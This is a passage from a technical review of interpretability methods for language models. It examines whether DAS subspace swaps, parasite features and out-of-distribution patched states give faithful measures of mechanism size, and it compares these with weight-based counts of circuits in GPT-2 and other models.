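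This offers an explanation for why, as Hase and colleagues (2023) reported, editing a fact often works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. If a rank-one edit can use a dormant pathway, its success is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact. Using such a pathway is not a flaw in the edit itself, since its purpose is to change the model.

### The reply from Wu and colleagues

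Wu and colleagues agreed that such directions are probably common in MLP layers between communicating heads. They objected to calling the directions illusions, arguing in part that the nullspace test can reject a good direction.

They applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides regard as a faithful direction. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the nullspace contains every direction perpendicular to that vector. The third unit, (0, 0, 1), splits into a nullspace part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The source state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4), and its dot product with the remainder is 0.8. Patching the remainder adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), which raises the output from 1 to 1.8. Patching the full direction raises it from 1 to 5, so the remainder produces only 20% of the full effect.

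That number depends on the remainder's length, which is 0.45, but the rule for swapping along a direction assumes a length of 1. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales both parts to length 1. This removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the result even worse. Along the rescaled remainder, (0, 0.89, 0.45), the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is 5 again.

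The test still can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The mixed direction's remainder points the same way as the third unit's, so after rescaling it also gives 5. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. But rescaling matters for GPT-2 because it means the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% did not come simply from using a shorter vector.

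Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a large nullspace part is not enough to show that a direction is misleading. A network's states vary in whatever directions its inputs and earlier layers produce, and later layers may use only part of that variation. In the toy network, every change of input moves the state along (1, 0, 1), although the output doesn't depend on the first unit. So there is no reason to expect a faithful direction to avoid the nullspace.

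They criticize the GPT-2 experiment for its small effect. Patching the learned MLP direction flipped 4.2% of the answers in a model that gets about 92% of them right. In their earlier study of Alpaca, by comparison, IIA was around 85% even on new kinds of prompts. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, so in their view there was no successful explanation to call an illusion.

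They also distrust the fractional measure. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a swap lowers it to 50.25%, the logit gap has fallen by about half, but the model's behavior has barely changed. This concern is fair for sentences with small gaps, especially since the published score averages the fraction over sentences. But the average gap in GPT-2 was 3.3 logits, much larger than the gap in their example.

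Makelov and colleagues defend the graded measure by arguing that a component may matter even if it can't change the answer alone, as with the single heads of layer 8. Three components as strong as the MLP direction would reverse the model's preference. The 46.7% effect is therefore substantial, but DAS users normally require a high IIA, and by that standard they would have discarded the direction.

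Wu and colleagues also warn against treating plots of how well a direction separates the inputs as causal evidence, because activations can correlate strongly with a concept and have little effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues had used such plots to show that the nullspace part separated the two name orders better than the remainder did, and took this as a sign that the remainder was dormant. The swaps in the table are causal, though, and they also support the reading that the remainder was dormant.

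The factual-recall experiment had much higher success rates but a different weakness. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and many directions could do that. Wu and colleagues argue that it would probably fail on other facts, so it is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

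Makelov and colleagues had examined overfitting in the name task by training on sentences with only two names. The resulting directions worked much better on those sentences than on new ones. Even with this small dataset, DAS found strong directions only in layer 8 and its neighbors. The 2024 conference version of their paper adds Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the reply, as an author. In it, they say their results suggest the effect is strongest when a search overfits to a small dataset.

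The objection about single pairs is weaker for weight editing. ROME changes one fact at a time, so a direction for one pair is a reasonable comparison. Such a direction can show that changing a fact by editing a layer does not mean the fact is stored there, even if it can't show how the model recalls facts.

### What each side established

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can produce the predicted output through activity that does not occur when the network runs normally. Their toy network proves that this is possible, and comparing the whole MLP with one direction within it gives good evidence that it happens in GPT-2. They did not find a direction in either experiment that flipped most answers on new inputs while depending on a dormant pathway. The name direction flipped too few answers, and the fact directions had no new inputs to be tested on.

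Wu and colleagues showed that the role of the nullspace is not enough to distinguish faithful directions from misleading ones. They also argued that any well-supported example could also be evidence of causal structure that the network has but does not normally show. A simple case is x − x + x, where two of the copies cancel. The MLP might likewise contain two signals about name position that normally cancel, and a swap along one direction would then disturb that cancellation.

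Makelov and colleagues considered this interpretation and could not rule it out. Real circuits contain parts that work against each other, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2. But they thought it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in every MLP layer that happens to lie between two communicating heads. The random-weight experiment supports their view, because random weights have no learned role in the task.

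Later researchers have mostly tried to measure or avoid the problem without agreeing on what to call it. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that swapping the whole state shows how much of an effect the network itself produces at that place, but not whether the effect is an illusion. They also note that even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful, had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. By their account, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes between harmless departures from a network's normal states and pernicious ones that activate hidden pathways. *Parasite Features* describes a related problem in which the direction that separates the inputs need not lie in the nullspace.

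Makelov and colleagues advised searching in the residual stream and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output. The residual stream is safer because every update at a token position passes through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP layer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice by intervening in the residual stream. It also chooses subspaces that share as little information as possible, without rewarding them for their effect on the output. This criterion makes a disconnected direction and a dormant one less likely to end up in the same subspace, because activating the dormant direction does not improve the search objective.

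### What a dimension of 1 measures

The residual-stream direction and the MLP direction in GPT-2 both have dimension 1, as do the third unit and the mixed direction in the toy network. The dispute doesn't change these numbers, since each is a correct count of the directions along which the experimenter swapped the state.

A measured dimension of 1 can describe different things. In the residual stream, there is good evidence that the heads before and after that point use the direction to communicate, so one dimension is a reasonable estimate of the size of the name-position signal there. In the MLP, Wang and colleagues count no components for the behavior, but the search still returns a dimension of 1. If the swap works by activating a dormant pathway, that 1 is the size of an intervention that can influence the answer, and there may be no mechanism there that the model normally uses.

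## Checking that the effect belongs to the model

Before reporting a small subspace dimension k as the size of a mechanism, a researcher can compare the effect of swapping the subspace with the effect of swapping the whole state. They can also check whether the subspace combines two unrelated directions, whether the swapped states resemble natural ones, and which inputs the result holds for.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

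Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect measures what the network itself transmits at a site. Published scores for a single direction are often higher, even though a direction is only part of the state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported a score of 109.8% for a single sentiment direction, on a scale where the whole state scores 100%.

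Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that when a direction scores higher than the whole state, the excess comes largely from the training objective, so it may not mean that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly. They prove that, to first order, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state separately add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. "To first order" means treating the output as changing at a constant rate as the state moves. Under this approximation, if one part scores 3.0 and the whole scores 1.0, the rest must score −2.0.

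To first order, swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

(d · Δ)(d · w),

where Δ is the source state minus the base state and w is the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. In their two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w is (0.92, 0.38), and swapping along it has an effect of 0.92 × 1.31 = 1.21. The perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21.

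The negative number comes from movement along the second coordinate, not from a mechanism that opposes the variable. The two inputs have the same second coordinate, but swapping along the halfway direction moves the state 0.35 along that coordinate, and swapping along the perpendicular direction moves it back by the same amount. If w is (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole state has no effect, while swapping along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant-pathway case that Makelov and colleagues described.

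The possible excess grows with the angle θ between Δ and w. When the output always depends on the same direction, the best single direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state, which is 1.5 times at 60 degrees and about 3.4 times at 80 degrees. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output on tasks with two possible answers. Most of the difference between two states there is perpendicular to the direction the output depends on, so the excess can be large.

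### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state, the residual stream after the final layer at the last token. Everything that affects the answer passes through this state, so swapping all of it has the same effect as replacing the whole input. They used this effect as the unit, 1.0.

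They trained a single direction with the usual cross-entropy objective, then trained again from the same starting points with a squared error, which penalizes effects above 1.0 as well as below it. With cross-entropy, the median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 across models, and the effect exceeded 1.0 in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. With the squared error, the effect's median distance from 1.0 was 3%.

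Cross-entropy has this effect because its loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the predicted answer, even past its certainty on the source input. At the same site and with k = 1 for both objectives, the direction from one had up to three times the effect of the direction from the other, so a score above 100% does not indicate a more compact carrier.

An inflated score can make k look too small. Suppose a researcher defines k as the smallest number of dimensions that reproduces 90% of the whole state's effect. A direction that carries less than half of the network's signal could still reach 90% by amplifying the part it carries, and the search would stop at k = 1.

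The last state is also a poor place to measure size. For a task with two possible answers, the output depends on almost the same direction for every input. Swapping along that direction reproduces the whole effect, so k is almost certain to be 1, however the model computed the answer.

Testing on new inputs doesn't reliably remove the excess. On the two-name task, cross-entropy directions stayed above 1.0 on new sentence templates in all 13 cases, but the excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences. Nearly every case above 1.0 with one dimension stayed above 1.0 with 2 to 64 dimensions.

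### Sites inside the network

At most sites inside a network, part of the signal takes another route, so the whole state's effect has to be measured at each one. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at 18,221 sites in six small models, where each site is a word or phrase at one layer. The DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of these sites.

In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, completes "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source sentence is a negative review. Swapping the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produces 0.09 of the effect of changing the input, while swapping along the learned direction produces 0.86.

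The whole state's effect might be small only because another word has to change at the same time, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured how much a site adds when swapped together with one other region of the same layer. This raised the whole state's effect for "cherished" only to 0.10, and across all the models DAS still had a larger effect than the whole state at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites the whole state had no significant positive effect even in combination, but DAS still changed the output, mostly by small amounts (median 0.04).

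Much of the excess passes through attention. A learned direction can make later heads attend to a token they would otherwise mostly ignore. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their base values, 58% of DAS's excess disappeared, while the whole state kept 90% of its effect. If fixing attention removes a direction's effect but not the whole state's effect at the same site, that is a warning sign. Dependence on attention isn't suspicious in itself, since GPT-2's name-position direction works by changing where the name movers attend.

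The choice of objective also matters inside the network. Training with a squared error toward the full effect of changing the input overshot the whole state's effect by a median of 0.09, because most sites transmit only part of the full effect. Training toward the whole state's effect at the same site gave a result close to that effect. The difference of class means, which isn't trained on outputs, also came close to it.

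### Reading published scores again

CausalGym ranks seven methods by how far their interventions shift the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that its released code passes the positions of the base and source tokens in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten tasks, DAS beats whole-state patching in all 90 published results, and the other methods do so in 76 of 600. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code, linear probes and the difference of means came close to whole-state patching on most of the 19 tasks, while DAS still beat it on all of them.

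DAS's lead was almost entirely excess rather than a result of finding better sites. When Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the whole state at the sites where DAS did best, the effect was about the same as at the whole state's own best sites. CausalGym's own control supports this. It subtracts each method's score on a version of the task with arbitrary labels from its score on the real task. By that measure, DAS did no better than the whole state on the median task at seven of nine model sizes.

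The sentiment direction's result above 100% may not need an explanation. A new run of the original code gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%, so the true value could be 100% or less.

IIA measures only whether the answer changes, which partly hides the problem. If whole-state patching already gives the predicted answer on every pair, an inflated direction can't score any higher. Two directions with the same IIA can therefore depend to very different degrees on effects that the network does not produce.

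When reporting a learned effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend first measuring the whole state's effect at the same site, alone and together with one other region. They then recommend reporting the ratio of the learned effect to the whole state's effect and attributing any excess to the objective. If the whole state has no detectable effect, they advise against treating the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. The following table shows results for the movie review.

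| Site | Effect of the DAS direction | Effect of the whole state | Ratio | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | The direction transmits part of the signal |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | The two agree |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | Mostly excess |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 | Mostly excess |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | None | No evidence that the network uses the site |

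The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients, so it uses little compute compared with the search. But it measures only the size of an effect, so the mixed direction in the three-unit network would pass even though it is the wrong direction. The check can also miss a real signal that the network spreads over three or more regions.

### Parasite features

A search can also join two unrelated directions that both affect the model's behavior. Sutter and colleagues begin their 2026 study of parasite features with a thought experiment. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that handles English grammar correctly. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female and has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number would let a swap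 of gender change "is" to "are".

This can happen in real models without an idle neuron. Real models have many directions that separate inputs by some feature (discriminative directions) and many that push the output toward a particular answer (steering directions). Unlike the disconnected directions of Makelov and colleagues, a discriminative direction can hold information that the model uses for something else. A steering direction can also be active on ordinary inputs.

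Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can link two such directions if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose the two classes of input are at least 10 units apart along the discriminative direction and vary by at most 1 unit within a class. Along the steering direction, suppose a push of at least 6 units always changes the output and a push of less than 1 unit never does. The map can multiply the difference along the first direction by 0.8 and add the result along the second. A swap between classes then pushes the state by at least 8 units and changes the output, while a swap within a class pushes it by at most 0.8 and doesn't. These conditions don't require the model to connect the two directions.

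A rotation has less freedom because it measures and changes the state along the same direction. An equal mix of two perpendicular directions passes on only half of the difference, so a separation of 10 gives a push of 5, which is too small here. Rotations are therefore safer but not immune, since Sutter and colleagues proved a similar theorem for them that requires a larger separation between the classes.

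The slightly richer maps in their experiments rotate the state and then apply a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. The experimenter swaps one of these two coordinates and so would report k = 1, but the swap can measure the state along one direction in a plane and change it along another.

The first task tried to make Pythia-1B appear to follow a deliberately absurd rule, that feminine subjects take plural verbs and masculine subjects take singular ones. Under this rule, swapping in "woman" for "man" should favor "are" over "is". All the subjects were singular, and the model normally prefers a singular verb for both genders. Swaps found with the richer maps still had strong effects in many layers, and swaps found with rotations had weaker effects.

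Results in other models varied. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best richer map raised the odds of the target verb form over the other form about 17-fold, and the best rotation about 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, both raised them about 12-fold, which suggests that ordinary DAS can also find parasite features, though Sutter and colleagues leave this open. Even a large change in the odds may not make the wrong verb more likely than the right one.

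This example is harmless in practice because nobody would propose that a model chooses verb number by gender. The carried 1 in two-digit addition is a plausible variable. Rotations had not worked well for it in Llama-3.1-8B, but a richer map succeeded at layer 20.

Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think this subspace is parasitic. The most convincing is that the same method could make a carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. The model very probably doesn't have nine other variables that each add a different number when there is a carry. If the method can find all nine anyway, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry.

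They also moved states to many points in the learned plane and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. In the same kind of map for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences instead lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

In the final test, removing the plane from the residual stream lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes instead gave 99.12% ± 0.13. The model can therefore add almost perfectly without the plane that seemed to carry the 1.

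A known weakness of this last test is that later components can compensate for a missing part, as GPT-2's backup name movers do. A small loss of accuracy is good evidence that the model doesn't need the plane, but weaker evidence that it doesn't normally use it.

None of this rules out a carry variable elsewhere or in a nonlinear form. But Llama may never need to compute a carry if it uses the circles that Feucht and colleagues found, because adding angles on a circle with period 100 gives the last two digits of the sum without one.

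A feature is parasitic only if its two directions are "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues say is hard to define in a deep network. We know from grammar that gender and verb number are independent, but for a plausible variable, a researcher has to rely on indirect tests such as steering by the wrong amount.

### States outside the model's normal range

Even swapping the right variable combines parts of two states, and the combination may never occur naturally. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues illustrate this with states that fill a disc. In their example, the source is the disc's rightmost point and the base is its top point. Combining the source's horizontal coordinate with the base's vertical coordinate gives a point outside the disc, 1.41 radii from its center. They prove that the only convex shape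 without this problem is a box whose sides line up with the swapped axes.

They also found the effect in language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Boundless DAS, adding a difference of class means, and replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction all produced states that were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. They measured this with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the points in one set to turn it into the other.

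Leaving the natural range is often harmless. If later layers depend only on whether a coordinate is positive, an unusually large positive value changes nothing. A swap is harmful when it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU neurons, where the network chooses class A if the sum of their activations is positive. Natural A inputs activate the first neuron or the second, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the difference between the class means to one of the B states activates only the third neuron. The network then chooses A, as predicted, but because of a neuron that no natural input activates.

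Such a state can also behave differently in another context. In an extended version of the example, the same patched state leads to the predicted answer in some contexts, but in others it leads to a third class that the unpatched network would not output there. A test that covers only the first set of contexts would not detect this.

To look for the problem, the experimenter can fit a flat surface to the natural states nearest to a patched state and measure how far the patched state is from that surface. The experimenter can then move the patched state back into the natural range and run the network again. In the example with three neurons, this removes the effect.

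Training can also discourage such states. Grant and colleagues penalized the distance between each patched state and the average of natural states with the intended variable values. For Alpaca, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering IIA. In a simulated task, training on this distance alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. There, subspaces whose swaps stayed closer to natural states also transferred better to classes absent from training, and distance explained 73% of the variation in transfer. Whether this holds for language models is unknown.

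A patched state within the normal range doesn't prove that the effect belongs to the model, because a parasite feature may move the state to one that the model produces on other inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz also note that a swap along one direction never moves a state farther than the full difference between source and base, so the size of the move alone won't look unusual.

### Which inputs the result holds for

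Testing on new inputs can expose overfitting, but parasite features can also pass this test. Sutter and colleagues used held-out problems for addition. In another task, a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) controlled whether Llama described the sentiment as positive or negative, even with nouns and adjectives that did not appear in training.

A moderate IIA can mean that the swap works fairly well on all inputs, or that it works perfectly on some and badly on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* distinguishes these cases by building a graph that links two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers. It then searches for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

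The first example is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C". At one site, a single DAS direction for the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. The graph separated inputs where "A and B" is false from inputs where it is true. When "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, so the test can't distinguish a direction that holds only C from one that holds the answer. One dimension is therefore a reasonable size for C but not for the whole answer. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always true, so high agreement is weak evidence.

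The same caution applies to a test in Llama-3.1-8B of a subspace for the language spoken in a city. The subspace's overall IIA on held-out cities was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Cities in each group share a language, so a swap that changed nothing would also score well there. The high scores therefore don't show that the subspace carries language, even for English and Spanish.

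In a third example, Gemma-2-2B read ten statements about people filling containers and had to say who had filled a particular one. Swapping the whole state at the last token was supposed to transfer the position of the relevant statement, but only 24% of pairs had a link. The swap worked mainly for the first three statements and the last one, and often failed for the six in between. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features picked out new inputs on which the swaps had an IIA of 98%. The model seems to use position for some inputs and something else for the rest, so measuring the dimension for position alone would leave out part of the mechanism.

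Grouping has its own risk of overfitting, because it selects inputs on which the swap has already worked. Using the classifier to test the groups on new inputs reduces this risk. A researcher should also check that the variable takes several values within a group and that swaps between those values succeed.

### A checklist for a claimed dimension

The checks below start with the one that takes the least work and applies most generally. This list omits the nullspace test because it can reject directions that the network uses.

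1. Measure the whole state's effect at the same site. If it has none, k is the size of an intervention, and there is no evidence of a mechanism there to measure. If the learned subspace has a larger effect than the whole state, train it again toward the whole state's effect and find k again, because the first k may be too small.
2. Hold later attention patterns fixed. If the learned effect disappears and the whole state's effect remains, the swap works mainly by redirecting attention, and k is not the size of the signal that the site normally transmits.
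3. Try to make the same input feature control an unrelated output. If this works about as well, the original success is weak evidence for the variable, and k should not count as the variable's size.
4. Remove the subspace and run the model normally. If the behavior survives, either the model does not use the subspace or other parts can replace it. In the second case, k leaves those other parts out.
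5. Compare the patched states with natural ones, and move them back into the natural range. If the effect disappears, k is the number of dimensions needed to control the output, which may differ from the number the model uses.
6. Test on new inputs, including new sentence constructions. If the effect disappears, k describes a pattern in the training pairs.
7. Find out which inputs the swap works on. If it works only on some, k may be the size of a simpler variable, and the full variable may need more dimensions. If the variable has the same value throughout a group, success within that group gives no information about its size.
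8. Repeat the search in a network of the same width with random weights. If the same k does equally well there, the result reflects the freedom of the search and says nothing about the size of a learned mechanism.

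## From one subspace to the whole computation

A subspace describes what passes through one place in a network, but not how earlier layers computed it or what later layers do with it. Either of those computations can be much larger than the subspace. In GPT-2 small, for example, the single direction for name position depends on several heads that write to it and on others that detect the repeated name.

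Measuring the whole computation also requires the sizes of the writing map, which turns the network's input into the value in the subspace, and the reading map, which turns that value into the output.

### When few dimensions give a short description

Neuroscience offers a case in which both maps are simple. In a recurrent network, neurons repeatedly send signals to one another, and a matrix J holds the strength of the connection between every pair. For 1,000 neurons, J has 1,000,000 entries. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2018), in *Linking Connectivity, Dynamics, and Computations in Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks in which part of this matrix has low rank. A matrix of rank 2 has the form

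J = m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ,

where m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂ are lists of 1,000 numbers each. Writing it down takes about 4,000 numbers instead of 1,000,000.

If r is the list of the neurons' current activities, the signals they receive from one another are

J r = κ₁m₁ + κ₂m₂, with κ₁ = n₁ · r and κ₂ = n₂ · r.

The lists n₁ and n₂ read two numbers from the whole population, and m₁ and m₂ send those numbers back to every neuron. Without outside input, κ₁ and κ₂ determine everything the network does next. The component count can be as high as 1,000, but the dimension is 2. The small dimension does reflect a short description, because the four lists and the neurons' shared nonlinear function are enough to run the network.

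Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also added random connections to their low-rank networks. They summarize the random part by its overall strength, which is enough to predict how such networks typically behave. Reproducing one particular network would still require all 1,000,000 entries of its connection matrix.

### When one dimension hides a large table

Suppose a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and has one neuron for each of the 10,000 possible pairs. Each neuron activates only for its own pair and adds an arbitrary stored value along a single direction v. The network outputs the coordinate along v.

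If the stored value is 0.7 for (3, 4) and 0.2 for (58, 21), swapping along v changes the output from 0.7 to 0.2. For every base and source, this swap has the same effect as swapping the whole state. The subspace has dimension 1, and the network does use that direction. But the writing map is a table of 10,000 unrelated values, and no short rule can replace it.

Counting the active neurons on each input would also miss the table's size, because only one neuron is active at a time. Measuring the size requires a count over all inputs.

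The later layers that read a subspace can also act as a lookup table. One coordinate could take 10,000 different values, and later layers could map each one to an unrelated output. The entailment subspace in BERT that split into two word identities is a milder case, since later layers still had to compute the relation between the words.

A small subspace therefore implies a small mechanism only if the maps into and out of it are also simple. DAS searches for the subspace without measuring how simple those maps are. Most attempts to measure them start from the network's weights.

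### Channels between attention heads

An attention head has one matrix that determines which tokens it attends to (the query-key matrix) and another that determines what it writes after reading them (the output-value matrix). In GPT-2 small, both have 768 rows and 768 columns but a rank of only 64. Singular value decomposition writes such a matrix as a sum of 64 terms,

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ.

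In an output-value matrix, each term reads the state along one direction v, multiplies the result by a strength s, and writes it along one direction u. The 64 reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the 64 writing directions.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used these terms to trace signals between heads in GPT-2 small. They started with a score from Elhage and colleagues that is high when one head writes along the directions that a later head reads:

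‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖),

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. For whole heads the score was too noisy to use, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Scoring the 64 terms of a head separately gave a much clearer result. One term of head 6 in layer 8, an S-inhibition head, had a score with a name mover in layer 9 that was five standard deviations above the average for that head's terms. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant term each. Two terms dominated the signal from a duplicate token head in layer 3 to the S-inhibition heads.

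These channels have one or two dimensions, and interventions suggest that the model uses them. Removing the dominant term from an S-inhibition head usually weakened the name mover's preference for attending to the right name by 7–14%, though one of the four heads showed little effect. Setting a head's output to a multiple of the term's writing direction shifted attention toward the first or the second name, regardless of which names the sentence contained. Swapping along the channel flipped 35% of the answers and reduced the logit gap between the names by 97.5%, somewhat less than swapping along the direction that Makelov and colleagues calculated. This is good evidence that the model uses the channel, because the channel did not come from a search that rewarded successful swaps.

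The number of dimensions also limits what a channel can carry. One dimension is enough to choose between two names, but a longer list needs more. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one of them, and had it supply the missing one. Three directions from the S-inhibition heads formed a space in which different regions corresponded to different positions in the list. With three objects, moving the heads' output to the correct region raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. With eight, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. The regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

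A single term takes about 1,536 numbers, a small part of the head's weights. But it covers only the last step of the writing map, leaving out how the head chooses which token to read and how the signal reached that token. Setting the head's output by hand bypasses both. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) adds the choice of token to the description. According to the paper, information passes between two tokens when they activate a matching pair of singular vectors in the query-key matrix and a singular vector in the output-value matrix.

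Small channels may not be universal either. Merullo and colleagues looked for one between a head that records the previous token and a head whose attention depends on that record, but found none.

### Thirty heads or two dimensions

That last connection is part of induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measures induction by both component count and dimension. The test gives a model 128 random tokens, then the same 128 again, and measures how much better the model predicts the second copy than the first.

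Wang chose the components by applying the score from Elhage and colleagues to all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and grouping the strongly connected heads. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads. Freezing the outputs of those 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the advantage on the second copy. Freezing random sets that matched the group's number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, and freezing only the five known induction heads removed 60.8%.

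Wang chose the dimensions by finding the directions in the residual stream that the weights of all heads use most, then keeping the two most closely tied to a token's position. Deleting these two directions throughout the network removed 82–96% of the advantage in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Copying depends on the two deleted directions, but so does much else. Deleting them also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats per token in GPT-2 small and by 8.6 in the largest model. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the largest model could barely predict text after the deletion. The deletion doesn't show what the rest of the copying mechanism needs, so we can't conclude that induction, with its 30 components, has only two dimensions.

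### Counting directions for a whole task

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, counted singular directions across an entire model. They decomposed the matrices of every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small into singular directions and learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each one. The training objective penalized the sum of the weights and any change in the model's output probabilities. As a direction's weight fell, more of its contribution came from an altered prompt, as in activation patching, except in the query-key matrices, where the contribution only became weaker.

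The tasks were choosing between two names, choosing a pronoun that fits a person's name, and completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Task | Terms removed | Accuracy of the reduced model | Accuracy of the full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 91.3% | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 75% | 77% | 86% |
| Later year | 95.2% | Not given | Not given | 33% |

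GPT-2 small has roughly 37,000 of these terms, about half in the heads and half in the MLP layers. If 8.7% of them remain for the two-name task, about 3,200 are left, each with one reading direction and one writing direction. Like the circuit of 26 heads, they cover the whole task, not just name position.

The true number could be lower, because the method can only keep or drop individual singular directions, so a signal that combines several of them takes up several terms. But the reduced model loses nine percentage points of accuracy, so 3,200 terms don't reproduce the full behavior. The result for years is even weaker. Each sentence allows several years, so a different output isn't always an error, but a 33% match is poor evidence that the remaining terms work as the full model does.

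The decomposition also shows that a single head can contain directions with different functions, which a head count combines into one component of the two-name circuit. In one name mover, head 6 in layer 9, Ahmad and colleagues found a direction that separates names from verbs such as "went" and "gave", and another that marks named entities. The strongest direction in that head responds mainly to the first token of the text, whatever the task.

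### Dividing the state without a hypothesis

We can also study the whole computation by dividing the entire state at each layer into subspaces, then using the weights to trace how heads connect them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, by Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn, provides a method for the division that needs neither a proposed algorithm nor pairs of inputs with a predicted answer.

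The method relies on a variable having only one value at a time. If a subspace holds only the previous word, then all the states right after the word "under" should lie close together in it. If the subspace also holds the position in the text, two states are close only when they agree on both, which is rarer. Huang and Hahn therefore learn a rotation that minimizes the average distance from each state to its nearest neighbor within each subspace. They start with subspaces of 32 dimensions and merge any two that share too much information.

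In GPT-2 small, this gave 11 to 13 subspaces in each of the four layers they tested. To compare the subspaces with known circuits, they swapped one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was in a few of them. The coefficient is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 when one subspace has nearly all of it. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

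| Variable | Layer | Concentration of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 |
| Position of the repeated name | 6 | 0.71 |
| Position of the repeated name | 8 | 0.63 |
| The repeated name itself | 8 | 0.50 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72 |

For the starting year, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points. The next most effective subspace, with 128 dimensions, lowered it by 5.4 points. The learned division scored 0.71 when averaged over these figures and versions adjusted for each subspace's dimension and variance. Subspaces built from clusters of sparse autoencoder features scored 0.56, the better of two PCA divisions scored 0.38, and random rotations scored 0.21.

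Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using these same five tests, so 0.71 is somewhat optimistic. But even their worst setting averaged 0.52, well above PCA. It seems variables from known circuits often occupy separate subspaces that one can find without knowing the circuit.

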